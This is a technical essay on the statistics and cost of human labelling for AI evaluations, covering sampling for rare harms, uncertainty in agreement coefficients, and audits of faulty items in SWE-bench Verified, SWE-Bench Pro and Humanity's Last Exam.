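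Very good safety scores need even larger checks. GPT-6 Astra's result on indirect prompt injection implied 21 failures in 10,000 attacks. People would have to check about 1,430 of the grader's verdicts without finding a mistake before they could rule out a grading error rate as high as the failure rate. They would also have to choose the verdicts at random, because they would learn little about the grader's errors on hard cases by checking 1,430 easy ones.

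### Sampling for rare harms

When harm is rare, a stratified sample can give a more precise rate than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose researchers stratify the worked example by the judge's verdict, and the harmful shares are those in the earlier table, 37.5% of the 800 flagged responses and 0.54% of the 9,200 passed ones. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. With 200 labelled responses, it depends on how the researchers divide them:

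| Sample | Standard error of the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 200 at random | 1.30 points |
| 100 flagged, 100 passed | 0.78 points |
| 73 flagged, 127 passed | 0.75 points |
| 190 flagged, 10 passed | 2.16 points |

Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and passed responses is as precise as a simple random sample of about 560 responses. The best split makes each stratum's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which here gives 73 flagged responses and 127 passed ones. Using nearly all the labels on flagged responses is worse than ignoring the judge's verdicts, because each of the 10 labelled passed responses would then represent 920 others.

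The table overstates how well the sample would measure missed harm. A sample of 100 passed responses would contain no harmful ones 58% of the time. The sample would then add nothing to the calculated standard error, although by the rule of three up to about 276 of all the passed responses could still be harmful. Stratifying by verdict improves the estimates of precision and of the overall rate, but a good estimate of sensitivity still requires labeling many responses that the judge passed. Researchers can label fewer if they have another signal of risk, such as a second judge with a lower threshold, and sample more heavily where it disagrees with the first judge.

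### How uncertain kappa is

Agreement coefficients vary from sample to sample too. Zhou and colleagues audited 185 responses and reported a kappa of 0.78 between their main judge and the adjudicated human labels for unsafe content, with a 95% interval from 0.594 to 0.914. That interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

They calculated the interval by bootstrapping. The responses came from 118 harmful requests, so they drew 118 requests at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa from the responses to them. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing whole requests accounts for the similarity between responses to the same request.

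The interval is wide because the judge, the adjudicated labels or both marked only 21 of the 185 responses as unsafe. The judge caught 14 of the 15 responses adjudicated as unsafe and raised 6 false alarms. If it had missed two more unsafe responses, kappa would have been 0.70. A second judge scored 0.755 because it raised one more false alarm, a difference too small for the audit to show which judge is better.

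The two people in the same audit had a kappa of 0.963 for unsafe content, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.00. Among the responses that both had labelled either safe or unsafe, they disagreed on only one. More than a third of the bootstrap samples would leave out the request behind that response by chance and show perfect agreement, which is why the interval reaches 1. The lower limit is probably too high as well, because there were so few unsafe responses and bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small samples.

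The two annotators in the worked example have a kappa of 0.42. The usual large-sample formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.71, and narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,740 responses with two labels each. James recommends publishing confidence intervals with agreement coefficients. Without one, a reader might take a kappa of 0.42 as evidence that these annotators are worse than a pair with 0.60, although the sample is too small to show a difference.

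### More items or more labels per item

The intervals so far concern the number of items, $N$. Researchers can also increase the number of labels per item, $K$, but if the total number of labels is fixed, a larger $K$ means a smaller $N$.

Write each label as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Labels vary for two reasons. Items differ in how likely people are to call them harmful, which gives a between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$. Labels on the same item also differ from person to person, which gives a within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$. Averaging $K$ independent labels on an item divides the within-item variance by $K$, and averaging over $N$ items divides everything by $N$. The variance of the mean score is therefore:

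$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

With a fixed total of $B = NK$ labels, this becomes:

$$\frac{K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

The within-item part depends only on the total number of labels. If that total is fixed, the between-item part grows with $K$, so one label per item is the most precise choice, however much annotators disagree.

The labels in the worked example allow an estimate of both variances. The annotators called 4.5% of responses harmful, so the total variance is 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.043. They disagreed on 5% of responses, and half of that, 0.025, is the within-item variance. That leaves 0.018 between items. With 400 labels in all, the options are:

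| Labels per item | Items | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.04 points |
| 2 | 200 | 1.23 points |
| 5 | 80 | 1.69 points |
| 10 | 40 | 2.26 points |

Between-item variance is 42% of the total, and kappa for these labels is also 0.42. They match because Scott's pi, which equals Cohen's kappa here, estimates this share. A low coefficient therefore means that much of the variation comes from the annotators rather than the items.

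Researchers still need a second label on a random part of the sample to measure agreement.

### When new items are expensive

The calculation changes if a new item costs more than another label on an existing one. In the worked example, the 10,000 responses already exist, so a new item costs almost nothing beyond its label. Other items are expensive to create. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues use as an example, has about 300 problems and needed more than 60 expert mathematicians to produce.

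If each new item costs $c_i$ and each label costs $c_l$, a study with $N$ items costs $N(c_i + Kc_l)$. For a total budget $C$, the variance of the mean score is:

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(c_i + Kc_l)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $K$. One, $K\sigma_b^2c_l$, rises with $K$, and the other, $\sigma_w^2c_i/K$, falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

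$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_i}{c_l}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{c_i}{c_l}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the agreement coefficient. If $K^*$ is less than 1, one label per item is best. With a coefficient of 0.42, the best number of labels per item is 1 if an item costs as much as a label, 4 if it costs ten times as much, and 8 if it costs fifty times as much. Because of the square root, large differences in cost change the answer only moderately. More labels per item also make sense when no more items are available, for example when a benchmark must cover a fixed list of known incidents.

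### Precision is not accuracy

All of this assumes that researchers want to know the mean label. If each response has a correct label, a precise average can still be wrong. In the earlier table on voting rules, a single annotator reported a harmful rate of 5.2% when the true rate was 3.5%, and labelling more items wouldn't bring the reported rate down.

Here are three ways to spend 600 labels from annotators with the same error rates. The total error combines the sampling error with the bias:

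| Design | Items | Average reported rate | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 600 | 5.2% | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Majority of three | 200 | 3.3% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| One label, then two more if it is "harmful" | 544 | 2.8% | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

Three labels per item work better than one here because the majority vote removes most of the false alarms, even though one is better by the variance formula. Collecting extra labels only where they are likely to change the result works better still, but it leaves a bias in the model's favour because nobody rechecks the harmful responses that the first annotator judged harmless. With several thousand items, that bias would be larger than the sampling error, and a majority vote on every item would be more accurate.

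### What resampled and simulated studies found

Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from machine translation and from ratings of offensive or unsafe language. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of up to 15 translation systems on 181 documents. Three people rated every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, and measured how often a repeated study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference.

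For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than collecting two ratings on half as many documents, as the formula predicts for average scores. But the raters were experts who used detailed guidelines, and each translation had only three ratings, so the researchers couldn't test large values of $K$. They also studied only rankings, which wouldn't change if a bias affected all the systems equally.

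*Forest vs Tree* seems to contradict this, concluding that adding labels per item is often more effective than adding items. Pandita and colleagues fitted statistical models to existing datasets and used them to simulate human labels and two AI models, one that answered the way the people did and a degraded version of it. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500 to find the smallest total needed to tell the two AI models apart reliably.

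The best design depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer on each item with the most common human label. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers. If 60% of people call a response harmful and a model does so 80% of the time, their total variation is 0.2, although their most common answers match. The table gives the approximate number of items and the labels per item for the smallest total that worked:

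| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 label | 8 items × 120 labels |
| DICES | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| D3CODE | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Riley and colleagues. The exception had 12 possible labels, so a few votes might often miss the most common one. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, the better model had higher accuracy in 86% of tests when each item had one label, but in 41% when 25 items had 100 labels each. The drop was probably in large part because voting gave both models the same answers, so they tied.

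*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this work by two of its researchers, concludes that three to five raters are often too few and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. It gives 100 to 50,000 as the number of items, but in the paper that range is the total number of labels. The figure of 1,000 also depends on how much the models differ, because the table assumes a fairly large degradation and smaller differences need more labels.

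The designs in the last column are also a poor model for a real benchmark. Eight comments or one tweet can't represent the variety a benchmark needs to cover, such as the different ways people are offensive. Such small samples are enough in the simulation because every simulated item comes from the same statistical model. A real AI system may handle most attacks well and fail on one kind, and only a broad set of items would reveal that failure. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other patterns of model error or test their recommendations on newly collected labels.

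Their results also suggest that such extreme numbers aren't always necessary. The table shows the values of $K$ with the lowest p-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if the models were equally good, but smaller values may also have passed the test. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best $K$ for total variation was between 1 and 10 on every dataset. For toxic comments it fell from 120 to 5, which would allow 200 comments instead of 8.

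### Why some scores need many labels

Some scores need many labels per item, because random variation in the labels adds to the measured error on each item, and adding items doesn't remove it. If 60% of people would call a response harmful, a perfect model predicts exactly 60%. But with only five labels, the observed share will usually be something else, such as 40% or 80%, so the perfect model will appear to be wrong by 17 points on average. A model that predicts 70% will appear to be wrong by 20 points. With 100 labels, the apparent errors fall to 4 and 10 points, and the gap between the models grows from about 3 points to about 6.

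In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated models that rate content on a scale. When they scored models by the average absolute difference from the mean human rating, adding labels per item reduced the p-value faster than adding items, up to about 100 labels per item. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels. When they counted only which model came closer to the human rating on each item, adding items helped more than adding labels per item, because small errors in the human average seldom change which model is closer.

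The requirement of 25,000 labels doesn't contradict the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree*, because the two studies used different kinds of labels and scores and degraded the weaker model in different ways. Neither total is a general rule. The studies agree more closely on whether to add items or labels per item. Many items with few labels each work better for an average score or a majority label, while a score that depends on the distribution or mean of each item's labels needs more labels per item.

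A safety benchmark that reports an attack success rate belongs in the first group, once its labelling process has dealt with false alarms. Ten or more labels per item are worth paying for if the benchmark scores a judge on how closely its probabilities match the split in human opinion.

### When the same people label many items

The formula for the variance treats every label as independent, but in practice each annotator labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. A strict annotator raises the reported rate of harm throughout. If the variance between annotators' average strictness is $\sigma_r^2$ and $R$ annotators do equal shares of the work, the variance of the mean score becomes:

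$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}$$

Adding items doesn't reduce the last term. The two annotators who checked the judge for Mishra and colleagues labelled 15.3% and 9.8% of the same 1,050 responses as harmful. That gap suggests a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of annotators, compared with about 1 point at most from the choice of responses. An estimate based on two annotators is very rough, but it suggests that adding a third would have reduced the error more than adding another thousand responses.

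Suppose annotators' rates in the worked example typically differ from the average by one percentage point. With two annotators and 200 responses, the standard error is 1.42 points. If the same two people labelled all 10,000 responses, it would still be 0.73. If 20 people shared those 20,000 labels, with two labels per response, it would fall to 0.28. This last reduction comes from using more annotators in total, so a study can achieve it even with one label per item by dividing the items among many people.

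Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring which person gave each rating. They resampled real ratings in two ways, either keeping track of the rater or treating the ratings on each item as separate from the rest. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the researchers kept the batches together, the number of labels needed to distinguish two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one label per item remained best. For a score based on average absolute error, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of labels per item rose from 9 to 20.

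For DICES, however, the newer study needed 5,000 labels for accuracy and did best with 40 per conversation, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had needed 1,000 labels with one per conversation. The newer study resampled the 350 real conversations instead of generating new ones from a fitted model, so its supply of items was limited. That may explain part of the gap, and it shows how much the recommended numbers depend on the simulation.

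A pilot can give better numbers for a particular task. In generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, researchers have several people rate the same items, estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, and calculate how precise other designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this for essay scores, treating both the writing tasks and the raters as samples from larger groups. But it had only two human raters, too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general differ. A pilot meant to measure differences between annotators needs more than the usual two, even if each labels only 50 items.

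Researchers can also assign the work so that annotators' habits affect the result less. Riley and colleagues found that rankings became much more stable when one person rated every system's translation of the same document, because a strict rater then marked down all the systems alike. This roughly doubled the stability for one of their two language pairs. In a comparison of two AI models, the same annotator should therefore label both models' responses to a prompt, without knowing which model wrote which. This helps only with comparisons, because the annotators' strictness still affects the figure when a benchmark reports one model's rate of harmful responses.

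Uneven workloads reduce the benefit of a large team. If one of ten annotators does half the labelling and the others share the rest equally, the team counts as only about 3.6 equal annotators in the last term of the formula. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, though their evidence is mixed. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English–German translations, but for English–Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the work. They attribute the English–Chinese result to unusually noisy ratings of individual documents.

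In the worked example, 1,000 labels could come from two annotators who both label the same 500 responses, or from ten annotators who share 800 responses, with a second person labelling a random 200 of them so that the researchers can measure agreement. If annotators' rates again differ by about one point, the standard error is 1.05 points with two annotators and 0.77 with ten. This calculation leaves out the cost of training eight more people, and poorly trained annotators could easily differ by more than one point.

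## When the test items themselves are wrong

OpenAI had people check many of SWE-bench's programming tasks in both 2024 and 2026, so the benchmark is an unusually good test of whether human reviewers catch faulty items.

Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI agent receives the report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests then grade the change. The programmers who originally solved the problem wrote the key tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

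### Three reviewers per task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with particular care. Three developers then reviewed each task separately and could see the issue, the original fix and the tests.

Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, developers answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 3, whether the issue was clear enough to attempt and whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests. On the second question, a score of 1 meant the tests might reject some unusual solutions, and a 2 meant they might reject perfectly reasonable ones. Developers could also report any other major problem.

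OpenAI combined the scores by taking the most severe, so a single score of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task, as was a single report of another major problem. This strict rule suits a filter because a false alarm only discards one usable task. The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. To select the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random.

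The developers often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the question about tests. For the question about clarity, they give 0.24 in one part of the paper and 0.21 in another. They also mention a moderator who settled disagreements, but OpenAI's own account describes only the most-severe rule.

At least one of the three developers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks. Suppose each task has its own probability of drawing an objection, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If agreement between developers has an alpha of 0.41, a typical developer would object to about 39% of tasks, and a fourth developer would object to about 13% of the tasks that the first three had passed. Some of those objections would be mistaken, but tasks that passed three reviews could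 clearly still have faults.

### Six reviewers for the tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and selected the 138 it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported.

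The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The number of tasks in each row below follows from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 reviewed | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check functions that the issue never mentions | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

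The audit therefore showed that at least 16% of the benchmark was faulty, not 59%. The 16% is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. For 59% of the benchmark to be faulty, about 215 of those tasks would also need serious faults, even though o3 solved them consistently.

The minimum of 16% is still well above an earlier estimate by Brand and Denain (2025), who put the faulty share of the benchmark at 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They based this on 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, of which they checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Their publisher, the research group Epoch AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still gives the old estimate there. Both teams started from model failures, but Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the tasks they read and the other team in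 59%. The result evidently depends heavily on how many people read each task and what they count as a fault.

OpenAI's audit also had no comparison group. Under the beta model above, six new developers would raise at least one objection to about 42% of the tasks that three others had passed, whether or not o3 could solve them. The second team's checks should have removed many weak objections, but the audit could also have included some tasks that o3 solved, without telling the engineers which ones. That would have shown how much of the 59.4% came from selecting tasks that o3 failed and how much from having more reviewers.

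### Two faults that reviewers passed

The task pylint-4551 concerns a program that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the issue, the diagrams should show declared data types, so that a text variable `a` would appear as `a : String`. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent can therefore produce correct diagrams and still fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

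The 2024 instructions warned reviewers about this fault, a test that relies on a new function name missing from the issue. The reviewers most likely missed it because they could see the original fix, which makes the import look natural. To see the problem, a reviewer has to imagine a different solution and work out whether it would pass the tests. A reviewer could also have noticed the name, considered it minor and given the task a score of 1, which would have kept it in the benchmark. Reading the issue more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the issue is clear. A model's failed attempt includes an error message that names the missing function, and it gives reviewers a different solution so they don't have to imagine one.

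The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. The task comes from a mathematics library with a function that finds whole numbers $x$ satisfying:

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

This means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, for example when $a$ is 289 and $p$ is 17. The original fix dealt with three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task includes the text of only one. Models often corrected the missing zero and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

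This issue also reads like a complete bug report, so nothing in it suggests that two others are missing. The page for the original fix lists all three, and the instructions told reviewers to open it. But they would have caught the fault only by matching each test to a sentence in the issue, which is tedious in an unfamiliar project. When Oliva and colleagues applied the same rules to 840 similar tasks, with two annotators each, the annotators' weekly alpha for the tests ranged from −0.012 to 0.39. Agreement was highest in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest on a project they didn't know well.

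### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew this advice in July 2026 after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

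Those 286 tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents examined each task several times by inspecting the project's code, running tests and studying the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

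The engineers also identified what was wrong with each task, and their answers overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. This agreement is weaker than it may appear, because the engineers often chose more than one of the four main categories. If their labels for a task covered two of the four, a category picked at random would match half the time. The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents chose it in 4.1% (about 30).

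The engineers' labels weren't independent of the automated analysis either. They formed a judgement from the task, the tests and the original fix, but could then read the analysis before choosing a label. This is a sensible way to find faults, because the analysis may include something that five people overlooked, but it is a poor way to measure agreement. If the engineers had recorded a label both before and after reading the analysis, the earlier labels would have measured agreement, and comparing the two would have shown how often they changed their minds after reading it.

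The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have encouraged them to expect a fault. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label, although OpenAI counts only 249 of them as broken. Mixing in some sound tasks would have shown how readily the engineers call any task broken.

Neither the agents nor the engineers examined the remaining 445 tasks, which OpenAI counts as sound in both of its percentages. If a tenth of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40%.

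In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because it includes changes made for reasons other than faulty instructions or tests. In 247 cases the main fault was in the grading software or its environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Another 21 tasks had miscellaneous edits or were removed, mostly without a confirmed fault. The remaining 212 (29% of all tasks) had faulty instructions or tests, including some whose instructions gave away the solution.

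Their work also suggests that reviewing only flagged tasks misses many problems. Two audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers examined every flag. A final pass then covered the whole set. The team repaired 119 tasks by stating a hidden requirement. Only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed flags. The other 94 came from the final pass, mostly in tasks that neither audit had flagged. Many of these repairs were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, so agents may have been guessing some requirements correctly, but the tasks were still unfair to an agent that made a different reasonable choice.

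### Questions written by experts

Faults are also common in benchmarks that experts write from scratch. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), contains 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

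The most thorough audit so far, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers every subject. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and the worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. The models' results give a better estimate of how many questions had changes to their text or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on those questions and by 10 points over the full set. If the gain came only from those questions, they made up about 26% of the set. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure.

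The higher scores don't prove that the new answers are right. The reviewers consulted models' answers when revising, and changing an answer to match most models' answers will raise scores even if the models are wrong. Some corrections are also debatable. One question asked how often a language model accepts words drafted by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because the two copies may round numbers differently on real hardware. The revised answer is "always", which is correct in theory.

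The exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which probably raised the error rate, because this kind of filter removes a much larger share of the sound questions than of the faulty ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong reference answer. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so about a fifth of the finished benchmark is faulty.

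### What model failures reveal and what they hide

The same effect makes failures useful for finding errors in an existing benchmark. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and rechecked every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the reference answers were wrong. The other rechecked questions were hard, depended on images or referred to material that the models didn't have.

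Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how closely faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified coincide with AI systems' failures. Two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and looked for tests that would reject a reasonable solution. Both models flagged 117 of the tasks (23%), despite the three human reviews in 2024. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 AI systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. The false-alarm rate was 4% on tasks known to be sound from earlier human reviews and agents' results, but it would probably be higher on borderline tasks.

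A language model might mistake a hard task for a faulty one, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests. When they regraded 2,186 failed solutions, 61% passed. They then forced the model to loosen tests that neither reader had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed too. Most of the passing solutions in this second group came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions that the researchers inspected were incomplete, and the looser tests no longer caught this. A pass under a looser test therefore suggests that the original test was faulty but doesn't prove it.

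Examining why agents fail can also reveal faults in a task that people miss when reading it. One of the two audits by Dan and colleagues compared each task's instructions, tests and original fix, and flagged 161 tasks. The other ran four agent setups on every task and asked a language model whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the reading audit had missed. In one of those 39, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, but the tests expected `Sample`. The reading audit flagged 146 tasks that the second audit did not, though some of those flags proved wrong.

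The main bias is that failures reveal only the faults that lower scores. If a test accepts a broken solution, the model passes and nobody investigates. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a function that was supposed to save data could do nothing and still pass. Faults that raise scores may be more common than those that lower them. *Veritas* (2026), which examined the graders of several benchmarks for AI agents, reports 91 findings of graders being too lenient and 29 of graders being too strict. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks still gave the reference solution full marks after the auditors removed part of it.

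A benchmark can inflate scores if its developers repair only the faults that reduce them. Suppose a model can truly solve 70% of 500 tasks, but fifty tasks have tests that fail every solution and another fifty have tests that pass every solution. The model would score 66%. If the developers repair only the tests that fail every solution, the score rises to 73%, so an underestimate of four points becomes an overestimate of three.

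The results also depend on which model's failures are used to choose tasks for checking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. If OpenAI had chosen tasks by GPT-5.2's failures instead of o3's, it could have missed faults like this one. It would also be unfair for a company to remove only the faulty tasks that its own model fails, because its model would move up the rankings even if every removal were justified. Using failures from several developers' models reduces both problems, though models trained on the same public code may have memorized the same details.

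Reviewers can look for faulty tests before a model's failure reveals them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from a training set called SWE-Gym by having AI agents write solutions that followed the instructions but differed from the original fix in a suspicious detail. If the tests rejected such a solution, the auditors had a concrete example, but someone still had to judge whether the solution was reasonable. The audit concluded that the tests wrongly rejected valid solutions in 1,091 tasks, but agents from two companies agreed on only 963 of these.

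People can do something similar. Dan and colleagues released a repaired instruction only after an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a solution from the new text alone that passed the hidden tests. This avoids the difficulty the 2024 reviewers faced because they could see the original fix. It would not reveal a test that is too lenient. To find one, someone has to write a wrong solution on purpose and see whether it passes.

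An audit that starts from failures also needs a random sample of the tasks that models pass, checked by reviewers who aren't told which tasks those are. If OpenAI's engineers had read a random 100 of the 362 remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found no faults, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about 10 of the 362 were faulty. The benchmark's error rate would then have been between 16% and about 18%, assuming the engineers recognised every fault in the tasks they read.

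## What human verification costs

If six engineers each read another 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they would write 600 reviews. Whether a benchmark's developers can afford such a check depends mostly on how long each label takes and who is qualified to give it.

### A formula for the budget

Suppose $R$ annotators each train for $h$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$. They then give $K$ labels to each of $N$ items, and each label takes $t$ hours. Only a share $s$ of the labels survives screening, so researchers must pay for $1/s$ labels to keep one. A share $d$ of the items goes to an adjudicator, who spends $t_a$ hours on each at a wage of $w_a$. If writing and piloting the instructions costs $F$, the total is:

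$$C = F + Rhw + \frac{NKtw}{s} + d N t_a w_a$$

Short texts are cheap to label. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers £9 (about $12) an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. The 5,000 labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, which pays for about 25 seconds of work at that wage. A model's response is usually longer than a TikTok comment, so one minute per response is a safer estimate. People in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) took 36 to 72 seconds per example to decide whether "they" meant one person or several.

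Screening crowdworkers can more than double the price of their labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the researchers paid every crowdworker but used only the responses of those they retained, which raised the cost of 100 examples from $40.98 to $93.33. They used only about 44% of the labels they paid for. Local students cost less than the screened crowdworkers, at $68.75 per 100 examples. The crowdworkers were cheaper per 100 correct answers ($59.82 against $85.13), but the $59.82 figure must include correct answers that the researchers discarded.

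Agent transcripts, the records of everything an AI agent did during a task, take much longer to check. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software expertise marked every error in such transcripts, and a first reading of a programming transcript took 40 minutes on average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) paid participants with scientific or technical backgrounds $50 an hour for coding work. This is only a rough guide to annotators' wages, because the participants were taking part in an experiment, not labelling data. Training might take two hours per person, as it did in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026).

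The table applies these figures to 1,000 items of each kind. It assumes 40 hours at $50 an hour for the instructions, ten minutes of training for each of 50 crowdworkers, and ten specialists whose labels are all usable. If pairs of crowdworkers disagree on 5% of responses, as in the worked example, three crowdworkers will split on about 7.5%, and an expert spends five minutes on each of those. A third specialist rereads 10% of the transcripts.

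| Cost | 1,000 short responses, three crowdworkers each | 1,000 agent transcripts, two specialists each |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and pilot | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Training | $100 | $1,000 |
| Labels used | $600 | $66,667 |
| Labels rejected by screening | $764 | $0 |
| Adjudication | $313 | $3,333 |
| Total | $3,777 | $73,000 |

For the short responses, wages for the labels that end up in the benchmark are only 16% of the total cost. Doubling the number of responses would raise the total by 44%, so a researcher who has already written good instructions has little reason to use a small sample. For the transcripts, labelling is 91% of the total, and doubling the sample would nearly double the cost. It makes more sense to save on second labels. If a second specialist read only a random fifth of the transcripts, the total would fall to about $44,000, and the researchers could still measure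 agreement.

The same cost gap applies to the calibration sample in the worked example. Two crowdworkers can label 200 short responses for $80 in wages, whereas two specialists would charge $13,333 to label 200 transcripts. When 3.5% of responses were harmful, researchers needed about 1,340 random responses to estimate the judge's sensitivity to within ten points. Labeling that many would cost $536 for short responses and about $89,000 for transcripts.

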